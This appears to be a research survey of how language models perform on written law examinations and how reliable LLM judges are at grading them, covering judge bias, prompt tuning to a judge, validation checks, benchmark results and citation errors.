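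Changing the judge on *LEXAM* reversed the order of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. It also reduced gpt-oss-120b's lead over Qwen3-235B from 6.3 points out of 100 with DeepSeek-V3 as judge to 1.2 with Qwen3-32B.

A preference for long answers was one of the first faults researchers found in LLM judges, but it may be fading. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models and found almost no such preference in any of them, although large effects were reported in 2023. It is hard to tell from ordinary legal answers whether this also holds in law, because longer answers often have more content. Nagl reports that text inside an answer can also sway an automatic grader.

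### Changes between runs and versions

An LLM judge can give the same answer different marks on different runs, but a judge whose verdicts are consistent can still be wrong. Norman and colleagues found that judges with very repeatable verdicts were often strongly biased by the order in which two answers were presented for comparison.

A new version of a grading model can be stricter or more lenient than the old one. Nagl cites a study of essay grading in which updates shifted a grader's severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. The same shift on the German scale would be 2.4 points out of 18, enough to turn a bare pass into a fail. A benchmark that adds new models over several years therefore needs to keep the same grader or regrade the old answers with the new one.

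Small changes in the instructions can also change a grader's verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tests this outside law by having five judges compare the same pairs of answers under six conditions. The conditions combine both orders of the answers with three rubrics: a standard one, a stricter one, and one that tells the judge to check the evidence first. This gives 30 verdicts on each pair. If a verdict changes when the answers are swapped, it depends on something other than their quality.

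### Writing for one judge

Students learn what a particular examiner likes, and a model's instructions can be adapted to an LLM judge in much the same way. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tried this with four models on *LEXAM*. They did not change the models, only the prompt that tells them how to answer:

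1. The model answers 60 practice questions, and an LLM judge scores the answers and comments on them.
2. The same model looks at the answers that scored lower than they had with *LEXAM*'s original prompt, identifies weaknesses in the new prompt, and edits it.
3. The researchers try the edited prompts on 240 other practice questions and keep the best one.
4. After six rounds, they test the final prompt on the 2,541 questions of the main set.

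They did this once with DeepSeek-V3 as a strict judge and once with Qwen3-32B as a lenient one, then had each judge score the answers from both sets of prompts. The table shows how many points out of 100 each model gained over the original prompt.

| Model | Tuned to strict judge, scored by strict | Tuned to strict judge, scored by lenient | Tuned to lenient judge, scored by strict | Tuned to lenient judge, scored by lenient |
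|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.4 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.0 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 6.7 |

Every score rose, often by more than the few points that separate leading models. So if only one of two models has a tuned prompt, comparing their scores is a poor way to tell which has more legal knowledge.

Prompts tuned to the strict judge gained less when the lenient judge scored the answers, which suggests that they had partly adapted to the strict judge's way of scoring. These prompts contained narrow advice, such as how to treat general partnerships for tax, apparently left over from particular practice questions. The lenient judge's comments led to more general advice about how to structure an answer. For three of the four models, the prompts tuned to the lenient judge beat the others even when the strict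 judge scored the answers.

Some of the improvement was probably real. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found that the original answers were weak and the new ones were fuller and legally plausible. The new answers were all longer, and the judges sometimes mentioned the length but did not deduct points for it. Ten answers chosen for their large gains cannot show what happened in the other 2,531. To find out, examiners would have to mark old and new answers without knowing which was which.

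*LEXAM*'s official score, the lowest of three judges' scores, was harder to raise. Tuning a prompt to that score added only 0.8 points for the one model tested, and that gain could be due to chance.

### Why agreement among LLM judges is weak evidence

Many researchers use several LLM judges and report how closely they agree. The four judges in *Magis-Bench* ranked the 23 models almost identically. Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.984. Pires and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores reflect real differences in quality, though they acknowledge in their limitations that "agreement is not the same as correctness". No examiner marked any of the answers.

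A high *W* was fairly easy to achieve here because the models' average scores ranged from 1.8 to 7.0, so almost any competent judge would rank the leading models above the smallest ones. Like a correlation, *W* also does not measure differences in leniency between judges.

The main difficulty is that language models tend to make the same mistakes, which also limited the evidence from the 26 judges in the Thai study. Suppose all four judges overlook fabricated authorities, which are statutes or precedents that do not exist or do not say what the answer claims. The judges would then agree perfectly while all ranking a model that invents many authorities too high.

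Pires and colleagues ran one check with a known result. They gave GPT-5.2 the official rubrics and had it write answers to all 74 questions, and the judges gave those answers an average of 9.96 out of 10. This shows that the judges give high marks to answers that contain what the rubric asks for, but not that they would mark down an answer that mentions every item and gets the law wrong, which the Polish judge failed to do.

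Making automatic graders agree more with one another does not necessarily make them more accurate. In Han and Kim (2026), *Agreement Without Alignment*, a language model rewrote the parts of a rubric on which five graders disagreed most. On one of three sets of non-legal texts, the graders then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change (the rank correlation moved by −0.007, with a 95 percent interval from −0.037 to 0.021).

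### Checks before use

Most of these faults can be found by testing the grader on answers whose correct treatment is already known. Nagl proposes a series of such tests, starting with those that need little or no expert time.

| Check | What should happen | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An empty answer | It scores close to zero. | The grader gives points for nothing. |
| A copy of the facts | It scores close to zero. | The grader rewards facts without any legal argument. |
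| A real answer with padding | The mark does not rise. | The grader prefers length. |
| The same answer without a key reason | It loses the points for that reason. | The grader assumes the missing step because the result is right. |
| The same answer with a fabricated authority | The mark does not rise. | The grader rewards anything that looks like a citation. |
| A defensible alternative | It keeps its credit. | The grader rewards similarity to the reference answer. |
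| Repeated runs | The marks hardly change. | The grader is unstable. |
| Blind human marks on fresh questions | The grader is about as close to examiners as they are to one another. | The grader's standard is wrong, or it shares a mistake with other LLM judges. |

In the case of the letters, a researcher can remove a key reason from a good answer by deleting the comparison of the two dates and leaving the rules and the conclusion. The answer should then lose the three points that the ten-point rubric gives for applying the rules. If a judge still gives it full marks, the judge is supplying the missing reasoning itself.

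Programs can produce some altered answers. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of LLM judges in several languages, uses them to cut off the end of a text, change its numbers, remove names or repeat sentences. Repetition makes an answer longer and worse, so a judge that scores the padded version higher is rewarding length. But a program that deletes sentences at random cannot identify the one the legal argument depends on, so a lawyer has to choose which sentence to delete.

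A program that looks up every cited provision can help an LLM judge catch fabricated authorities. Liao's did this for the Taiwanese answers, and a similar program could have flagged the nonexistent article in the Polish judgments. Nagl also wants the judge to quote the passage that earns each point, so that a program can confirm that the passage is in the answer. A genuine quotation can still be misleading, for example if the candidate states a rule only to reject it.

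A defensible alternative takes more work to produce, because a lawyer has to write a sound solution that departs from the reference answer. Nagl adds a similar check for follow-on errors. Answer Q would suit this check because it gets the rule on acceptance wrong and then applies that wrong rule consistently. Its mark should fall only as far as the examiner's policy on follow-on errors allows. If the researcher then adds an unrelated mistake, such as the wrong arrival date for the withdrawal, the mark should fall again. A judge that passes only the first half of this test may be lenient about everything after the original error.

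Nagl searched the literature up to 12 October 2026 and found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested on defensible alternatives or follow-on errors. High agreement with examiners does not show that a grader handles these cases correctly if few of the scripts contain them. German law protects candidates in both situations, so a wrong mark there is most likely to be unlawful.

Nagl and colleagues checked *BenGER*'s judge by running it three times on the same answers, comparing it with five other LLM judges, and having three people mark answers blind. Researchers evaluated *LEXAM*'s judge with the alternative annotator test. Nagl also lists *LeMAJ*, a 2025 study in which legal experts and an automatic grader assessed answers containing deliberate errors. The grader's correctness scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.26 on the study's own data, but at 0.70 on questions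 from another benchmark.

Repeated runs are more informative if researchers vary one thing at a time. They can mark a sample of scripts several times with the same judge and rubric, then change the rubric, then the judge, and compare the variation from each source with the real differences between scripts. They should count wrong passes and wrong fails separately, because the two can cancel out in an average error. A bad rubric may still produce stable marks, since it causes the same mistake on every run.

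Only marks from human examiners can show whether the grading standard is right. The examiners must not see the LLM judge's marks or one another's, and the questions must be new to the judge. If researchers used a question to adjust the prompt, fifty fresh scripts on it show how well the judge grades that question, not how well it will grade the next examination.

A single "correct" mark is a poor target when examiners can reasonably give different marks. Nagl cites research outside law in which automatic graders chosen for agreeing with forced single labels performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen by a method that allowed several valid ratings. For the contested Thai answers, researchers could accept marks that fit either the strict or the lenient reading and count only the rest as errors.

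## How well do current models do on written law examinations?

The best models from the first half of 2026 write law examination answers about as well as strong students. GPT-5.5 earned mostly As on final examinations at a US law school, and two other models scored within a point of the best of 42 students in a Thai mock bar examination. Large benchmarks rank many more models, but few include human candidates, so their scores are harder to interpret.

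### *LEXAM*'s essay questions

Fan and colleagues built *LEXAM* from 340 examinations that the University of Zurich set in 116 courses between 2016 and 2023. It has 2,841 open-ended questions in German or English, each with a professor's reference answer. These answers average about 250 words, so a typical question is more like one part of a German case than a whole one.

GPT-5 has the highest average score, 70.2 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro follows with 67.4, two Claude Sonnet models score just under 63, and GPT-4o scores 56.9. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scores 10.0. All of these models came out in 2025 or earlier. The newest models tested in the paper, such as Claude-4.6-Sonnet, answered only the multiple-choice questions.

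Newer models do not always score higher. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.4, 12 points below its predecessor, possibly because Fan and colleagues limited reasoning models to 8,192 tokens (word fragments) for their reasoning and answer combined. A model that reasons at length could reach that limit before finishing its answer. GPT-5-nano's scores fit this explanation. It averaged 27, the same as the older Gemma-2-9B, but its scores varied much more from question to question, as they would if some answers were cut short.

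The benchmark could also overstate how well models answer new questions. Fan and colleagues downloaded the examinations from a public website, so some models may have seen the questions and solutions during training.

### What a score of 70 means

The judge's score measures how closely an answer matches the professor's. For the human experts who checked the judge, 7 points out of 10 meant that an answer reproduced about 70 percent of the relevant content, and they deducted more points for more serious errors. The judge's instructions are similar. GPT-5's typical answer therefore covers most of what the professor wanted, but misses a substantial part or gets it wrong.

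The judge's scale has no pass mark, so the score does not mean that 70 percent of GPT-5's answers are right or that it would pass in Zurich. Scores also vary widely between answers. The average's published sampling error implies a standard deviation of about 21 points, so roughly one answer in six would score below 50 if the scores are normally distributed.

GPT-4o is both a candidate and one of the three LLM judges in *LEXAM*. It gave its own answers an average of 66.2, while the other two judges gave them 66.1 and 67.4, so its scores show no obvious self-bias. Only the lowest of the three scores counts, so a judge cannot raise its own result above what the others give it. Qwen3-32B, also both a judge and a candidate, gave itself 56.7 when the others gave it about 45. Fan and colleagues see this as self-bias, but Qwen3-32B also scored other weak models, such as gpt-oss-20b, higher than the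 other judges did by a similar margin.

No human score exists for the essay questions. In an appendix, Fan and colleagues report a comparison with two people, but it covers only 30 four-option multiple-choice questions on Swiss law. A bachelor's student got 18 right (60 percent), and a lawyer with doctoral-level training got 24 right (80 percent). These results don't show how either person would have done on the essays.

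### Complete German case solutions

The results for *BenGER* are newer. They are also easier to relate to a real grade, because its judge converts scores to the German scale. An answer needs 50 points out of 100 to pass. Nagl and colleagues tested 12 models, and the table shows how five of them performed on the 581 cases from the law students' journal and the 15 new cases.

| Model | Journal cases: average score | Journal cases: passed | New cases: average score | New cases: passed |
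|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8 | 83% | 68.3 | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 78% | 66.6 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.7 | 76% | 69.3 | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5 | 50% | 58.9 | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.7 | 46% | 58.6 | 73% |

Small differences in average score can mean large differences in the pass rate when many answers are close to the pass mark. Gemini's average score on the journal cases is 10 points higher than Sonnet's, but Gemini passes 83 percent of the cases and Sonnet passes 50 percent.

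The 83 percent pass rate on the journal cases is hard to compare with results on the first state examination, which about 30 percent of candidates fail. The journal cases range from beginners' exercises to state examination problems, and an LLM judge marked the answers. Nagl and colleagues also collected 220 human solutions to the 15 new cases, mostly from law students with two hours per case. Participants who could use any language models they chose scored higher than those who worked without them.

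Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, set a longer task. They asked 32 models to write a complete opinion on each of 81 public-law cases from a University of Passau course that prepares students for the state examination. The reference solutions average about 7,000 words and cite 52 different provisions. The facts mention only about four, so models have to find nearly all of the relevant law themselves.

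Without access to statutes, the models scored between 4.8 and 76.4 out of 100. Three LLM judges marked each opinion, and the median counted as its score. The judges passed two of the checks that Nagl recommends. They gave 100 points to the reference solutions and 0 to copies of the facts or solutions to the wrong case. The cases are not public, and the researchers found no sign that any model had memorized a solution.

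German candidates can consult printed statutes during the state examination, so the researchers also tested seven models with statutes retrieved by a search system. This raised scores by at most 4.1 points, and three models did not improve significantly. Supplying the provisions cited in the reference solution raised scores by only 2 to 6 points. Lack of access to the statutes therefore cannot explain most of the lost marks.

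### Models and students in the same examination

The Thai mock examination is the best direct comparison, because the examiners did not know that any of the candidates were models. The 42 students and legal practitioners had three hours, wrote by hand and could not use electronic aids. Each model answered once, without search tools, and was told to write like a student. Akarajaradwong and colleagues then transferred the models' answers to the same kind of booklet and shuffled all the scripts together.

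| Candidate | Partnership | Directors | Shareholders' meeting | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Average of the models | 3.00 | 5.25 | 4.88 | 13.12 |
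| Average of the students | 3.86 | 4.45 | 3.73 | 12.04 |

The models averaged 13.12, below the usual pass mark of 15 but slightly above the students' 12.04. The difference between models and students could easily be due to chance, and the eight models varied too much in strength for their average to describe any of them well. Claude and Gemini scored 20, and the best student scored 21. Three of the eight models passed (the paper's text says two), as did 15 of the 42 students.

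Most models did badly on the partnership question. Candidates had to separate the rules on how partners run the business among themselves from the rules on what they owe to outsiders, and then apply the second set. GPT-5.4 Pro got 2 out of 10 on it, but 7 on each of the other questions. The exam has only three questions, so one mistake like this can decide whether a model passes.

Other examiners could have given any model or student a quite different total, as the dispute over the directors question showed, but the same examiners marked both groups.

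Professors at the University of Maryland have given their finals to OpenAI's models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. In spring 2025, o3 received three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B, according to The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025). Three semesters earlier, the professors found that GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned between a B+ and a D.

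A year later, GPT-5.5 received two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+, as TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports. The professors saw no clear improvement and thought that GPT-5.5 might even have done worse. That depends on the measure. It earned fewer A+s than o3, but its average on the usual US scale, counting an A+ as 4.33, was between 3.9 and 4.0, compared with 3.8 for o3. (The range reflects some doubt about whether two of the grades were As or A−s.)

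The professors also attribute one of o3's lowest grades to human error. They attribute another, in administrative law, to training data that ended before the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had required courts to defer to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Without those two grades, o3 also averages 4.0.

Eight grades per year on different examinations cannot show whether progress has stopped. A curve also makes progress harder to see near the top, because no answer can score higher than an A+, though GPT-5.5 still had room to improve on six of its eight examinations. The abstracts do not state whether the professors knew which scripts came from the model. As with GPT-4's bar essays, that knowledge could have affected the grades.

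*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) used blind marking to compare models with the top scorer in an Indian law examination. The researchers left out the legal drafting exam paper because of its strict layout rules. In a trial marking of one draft, an evaluator found formal defects so widespread that they judged it "not evaluable".

In a blind test described by Stanford (2026), sixteen US law professors compared answers to students' questions about contract law. They preferred the AI's answer to another professor's in 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This suggests that models can explain the law well, but the answers were meant for tutoring, and the professors did not give them examination marks.

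### Why marks from different examinations are not comparable

| Examination | Date of results | Model and mark | Grader | Human yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Zurich essays (Fan and colleagues) | 2025 models | GPT-5: 70.2 out of 100 | Lowest of three LLM judges | None for essays |
| University of Maryland finals (The Faculty Lounge) | Spring 2025 | o3: A+ to B | Professors | Students on the same curve |
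| Thai mock bar examination (Akarajaradwong and colleagues) | Early 2026 | Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro: 20 out of 30 | One blind examiner per question | 42 candidates, average 12.0, best 21 |
| German journal cases (Nagl and colleagues) | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 61.8 out of 100, 83% passed | One LLM judge | None on these cases |
| University of Maryland finals (TaxProf Blog) | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5: A+ to B+ | Professors | Students on the same curve |
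| University of Passau cases (Zubaer and colleagues) | November 2026 | Best of 32 models: 76.4 out of 100 | Middle score of three LLM judges | None |

GPT-5's 70 on the Zurich exams in *LEXAM* and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 62 on the German cases in *GPBam* are not directly comparable, although both scores are out of 100. The *LEXAM* score measures how much of a short reference answer the model reproduced, while the *GPBam* score is a weighted total over ten criteria, with 50 as the pass mark. Both benchmarks use three LLM judges, but *LEXAM* takes the lowest of their scores and *GPBam* takes the median. Averaging the judges' scores instead would raise GPT-5's *LEXAM* result by seven points, about as much as its lead over the best Claude model.

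Comparing models with students does not solve the problem either, because the result depends on which students took part. The same script could earn an A in one class and a B in another. To link two examinations, researchers would need some candidates to sit both and the same graders to mark both sets of answers. Until someone does this, readers can safely compare results only within a single row of the table.

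The table also does not include the newest models. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 rank near the top of Vals AI's leaderboard of short legal tasks, but nobody seems to have published human-marked examination essays by them or by GPT-6.

### From examinations to legal work

An examination gives the candidate all the facts and usually limits the law to what a course has covered. Nagl describes the examination case as a stand-in for the file a lawyer or court receives, but does not assume that findings about one hold for the other.

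*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested legal research, a common part of legal practice that most examinations leave out. Fifteen US attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 research questions, each with a reference answer and a list of criteria. Thirteen models from February to June 2026 could search the web and a database of court decisions before answering. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion and all its cited sources were verified.

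In one question, a trucking company leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance company that bought them from the manufacturer. The cooling units fail, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The lease requires the trucking company to keep paying whatever happens. The examinee must decide whether the trucking company can stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects. The answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 both failed. Claude cited eight sources, all valid, but missed one of the 12 criteria, while Kimi met all 12 but cited no authority.

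| Model | Fully correct | Partial credit | Fully correct without tools | Partial credit without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9 | 85.4 | 8.7 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 83.4 | 6.8 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5 | 85.6 | 7.3 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8 | 75.4 | 6.5 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6 | 68.0 | 2.2 | 42.6 |

*All figures are percentages. Partial credit is the share of the weighted criteria that an answer met.*

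GPT-5.5 earned mostly As in Maryland but gave a fully correct answer to only 40 percent of the research questions. Much of that contrast comes from the scoring, because a fully correct answer must meet every criterion. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 scored 83 percent, which would be a good mark in most examinations. The typical question has nine criteria, and a model that met each one 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, would meet all nine only 23 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than 23 percent because its misses were concentrated in the harder questions.

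The standard is strict because a client can lose a case over one missed exception. Across all the models, about 41 percent of the failures involved a central criterion, such as the main legal conclusion. No lawyers answered the same questions under the same rule, so Claude Opus 4.8's score of 42.9 percent does not show that it is worse than a lawyer at this work. The scores are fairly trustworthy, since the LLM judge agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87 percent of the criteria in a test, while the attorneys agreed with one another on 83 percent.

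The ranking of models is better evidence of whether examination results carry over, because it does not depend on how lawyers would have done. On the German journal cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 10 points. On the research questions, Sonnet was fully correct nearly twice as often as the preview version of Gemini. Without tools, Gemini earned slightly more partial credit than Sonnet, so it seems to have fallen behind in finding and using sources, which a closed-book examination does not test. Gemini cited an average of four sources per answer, and Sonnet cited almost 11.

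Tools also helped far more here than retrieved statutes did in *GPBam*. Partial credit rose by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with a few points out of 100 for the German opinions. The research questions often depend on a particular court decision or a recent change in the law, and the models could keep searching until they found it. In *GPBam*, they received a fixed selection of statutes and no case law.

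Lawyers also use models as assistants, and a model that makes mistakes on its own may still help someone who can correct them. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomized trial with law students near the end of their studies. There were 127 students, according to BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed* (2025). They did six realistic legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a tool that looks up legal sources), or without AI.

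Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by 50 to 130 percent. The tools did especially well with complex tasks, such as writing a persuasive letter or analyzing a complaint. In the earlier trial by Choi and colleagues, GPT-4 mainly made students faster. Both tools in the newer trial date from 2024, so current models might help more. The results may not apply equally to experienced lawyers, who have less to gain from basic help and are better at spotting mistakes.

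Better models do not remove the need for judgment. In the later Minnesota trial with about 100 students, those who had used AI to combine legal sources went on to write better analyses without it, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. All the students then revised their memos with AI. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse. Chance alone would produce some of these changes, as in the earlier comparison of students' examinations with and without GPT-4. Comparing them with a group that revised without AI would show how much of the decline the models caused.

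## At which steps does the models' legal reasoning break down?

Language models now write fluent, well-organized law answers but lose most of their marks on the law itself. Weaker models often argue from the wrong rule. The strongest models usually find the right rule but sometimes write at length without properly addressing the point that decides the case. Models from 2024 and 2025 also invented or misdescribed most of the precedents they cited in Japanese bar essays.

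### Three sets of graded answers

The most detailed marking by human experts is in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus on 21 questions from the written papers of 2021 to 2023. (Jungmin Choi, the first author, is not the Choi of the Minnesota studies.) In one question, a trader with a single truck agrees to buy five kilograms of matsutake mushrooms for 500,000 yen. The candidate reads nine numbered facts and must decide whether the seller can claim the price.

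Each model answered every question three times. It first saw only the question, then the question with some earlier questions and sample answers, and finally all of these plus the text of the relevant statutes. Seven experts from a Japanese law faculty, one per subject, marked the 189 answers.

| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
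| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 30.4 | 37.1 |

*Average marks out of 100.*

The overall average was 25.6. In the real examination, a score below 25 percent means immediate failure. The experts rated 162 answers poor, 17 adequate, 10 good and none excellent. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these marks are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

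The newer German results come from *BenGER*, whose answers Nagl and colleagues collected in May 2026. The LLM judge gives up to 20 of 100 points for the correct result, and up to 15 each for knowledge of the law and subsumption. Issue spotting, choice of legal basis, emphasis and method are worth up to 10 each. The last 10 points are for form, with up to 5 for organization, 3 for language and 2 for formalities such as citation style.

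*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 649 tasks in Chinese law. Legal experts wrote 12,337 yes-or-no criteria for the answers and sorted them into six dimensions. Only 176 of the tasks are examination questions, and the rest come from people seeking legal advice. The published scores for each dimension combine both kinds of task.

### Good form, weaker law

Nagl and colleagues publish each model's total score and its score on the seven dimensions that concern reasoning. Subtracting the reasoning score from the total gives the score for form.

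| Model | Reasoning (seven dimensions) | Form (three dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59 | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 82 |
| Llama 4 | 32 | 76 |

*Percentage of the available points on the 581 journal cases. The last column follows from the published scores.*

Gemini 3.1 Pro outscores Llama 4 by 28 points on reasoning but only 8 on form, so a reader who judges answers by their headings and vocabulary would hardly notice that Llama 4 is much worse at legal reasoning.

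The Chinese answers show the same contrast.

| Model | Legal accuracy | Reasoning and logic | Completeness | Clarity and structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.5 | 79.1 | 73.9 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 69.5 | 77.1 | 72.0 | 94.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.6 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 92.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.2 | 65.9 | 54.1 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.8 | 63.9 | 63.9 | 86.0 |

*Percentage of the available points, from Chen and colleagues.*

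All 13 general-purpose models scored at least 86 percent on clarity, and all of them scored lower on legal accuracy than on reasoning. When ranking six of the models, the judge agreed with three legal experts on 90 percent of pairs. That check covered overall rankings, so it doesn't establish that the scores for each dimension are right.

### People and graders on the German cases

Thirty-three people wrote solutions to *BenGER*'s 15 new cases. The 65 solutions written without AI, when statutes, legal databases and the internet were allowed, averaged 50.0 points, and 52 percent passed. The 155 solutions written with AI averaged 65.7 points, and 88 percent passed. That is about the same average as the four leading commercial models achieved on their own, 65.8.

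Less experienced participants more often skipped the cases they were meant to solve without AI, so the two groups of solutions are not perfectly comparable. Among the 23 people who solved cases both with and without AI, AI raised the average by 13.1 points. Human reviewers found a similar gain of 13.6 points in a sample of 30 solutions, but that sample was too small to rule out chance.

The scores for individual steps are only as reliable as the grading. Three reviewers independently marked each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written them. Averaging the three marks raised the reliability from 0.63 to 0.84. The highest and lowest marks for the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100.

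The judge's marks correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76 for solutions by people, but only 0.64 for solutions by models. Kappa for passes and failures was also lower for models' solutions, at 0.40 compared with 0.60 for people's. Under the alternative annotator test, which gave the judge a small advantage for its lower cost, the judge could replace three of the five reviewers on solutions by people and none on solutions by models.

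Only 15 of the solutions came from models, so that second finding is uncertain. But every count of the models' errors in *BenGER* depends on this judge's marking of model-written solutions. The judge and the reviewers agreed most about results and issue spotting, and least about terminology and formal correctness. Even for results, the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.62 when a model had written the solution.

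### Spotting the issues

A candidate who misses an issue loses more than the points for naming it. In the case of the letters, a candidate who doesn't notice that the seller's withdrawal raises a question of timing won't compare the dates, and so also loses the points for application.

Early models missed many issues. ChatGPT clearly identified only one of five issues in a Minnesota constitutional law essay. For current models, the best available figure is the completeness score in *LEXRUBRIC*, where the top models met about three-quarters of the weighted criteria. This score also covers procedures, risks and exceptions, and only 80 of its 1,505 criteria belong to examination questions, so it mainly measures how fully a model advises a client.

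Examination questions seem to be easier for the leading models than requests for advice. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 81.6 percent on the questions and 72.8 percent on the requests. On 117 of the 649 tasks, no model reached 75 percent, and the published averages imply that only about 14 of those 117 were examination questions.

Some answers may miss issues because the model reached the length limit, which cut off six of Qwen3.5-122B's 15 answers to the new German cases and two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A grader can't tell whether the model would have spotted the issues missing from the end of a cut-off answer.

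### Finding the right rule

A model can follow every step of the prescribed method but use the wrong rule. In the example of the letters, it might ask whether the seller had the right to terminate the contract, set out the requirements for termination, and apply each one to the facts. The analysis could be well argued, but it wouldn't answer the question, which was whether a contract existed.

Nagl and colleagues call this pattern "wrong-norm framing" and counted it and four others in 6,959 solutions to the journal cases. The table groups the models into four leading commercial models, two smaller commercial models and six with freely available weights.

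| Pattern | Leading commercial | Smaller commercial | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound method, wrong legal rules | 3.3 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| Long but shallow | 20.2 | 4.6 | 13.5 |
| Short or missing subsumption | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Right result, weak subsumption | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Wrong result, sound subsumption | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*Percentage of each group's solutions.*

Open-weight models argued from the wrong rules more than three times as often as the leading commercial ones. The five patterns do not include missed issues, and a solution can have several faults without fitting any of the patterns.

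A model can know the text of a statute without recognizing when it applies. *CLaw* (2025) tested ten models on both skills in Chinese law. Models that recalled statutes accurately generally received higher ratings for their reasoning about cases. Doubao-1.5-Pro was an exception. It recalled statutes well but was worse than models that had memorized less at working out from the facts which articles governed a case.

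### Citing authority

A law school graduate checked every mention of a statute or precedent in the Japanese essays to measure how common fabricated authorities were. The graduate counted a mention as false if its name or number did not match a real source, or if the quoted content contradicted the source.

Of 2,575 mentions of statutes, 381 (14.8 percent) were false, compared with 295 of 441 mentions of precedents (66.9 percent). The false mentions probably include some slips, such as a wrong date for a real case, as well as inventions, and either kind leaves a reader unable to find the source.

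The models differed greatly in how much they cited.

| Model | Mentions per answer | False mentions per answer | False share | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 28.7 | 8.6 | 30% | 29.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 12.7 | 1.5 | 11% | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 0.7 | 11% | 16.9 |

*Calculated from the counts and marks that Choi and colleagues published for 63 answers by each model.*

GPT-4o had the lowest share of false mentions and by far the lowest marks. It made few false claims about authorities partly because it cited so few. An answer that cited no authorities would contain no false mentions, but it would leave out much of the law. The number of accurate mentions is more informative: about 20 per answer for o3, 11 for Claude 3 Opus and 6 for GPT-4o.

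The expert marks also did not reflect how often o3 got its sources wrong. o3 made nearly six times as many false mentions of sources as Claude 3 Opus but received the same average mark. Seven of the experts' comments on o3's answers mentioned invented sources. The experts may not have looked up every citation, or they may have noticed more false citations than they commented on and considered them less important than other faults. A benchmark that relies on examiners' marks therefore needs a separate citation check.

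Supplying the relevant statutes reduced the share of false citations for all three models, from 18 to 5 percent for Claude 3 Opus and from 31 to 23 percent for o3, but only from 11.5 to 10.2 percent for GPT-4o. The supplied material contained no precedents, which the models cited less reliably than statutes.

Nobody seems to have repeated this count with bar essays by the leading models of late 2026, but citation problems persist. In a third of its civil-law responses in Liao's Taiwanese test, the 2026 model Qwen3.6 Flash chose the right option but missed the governing provision.

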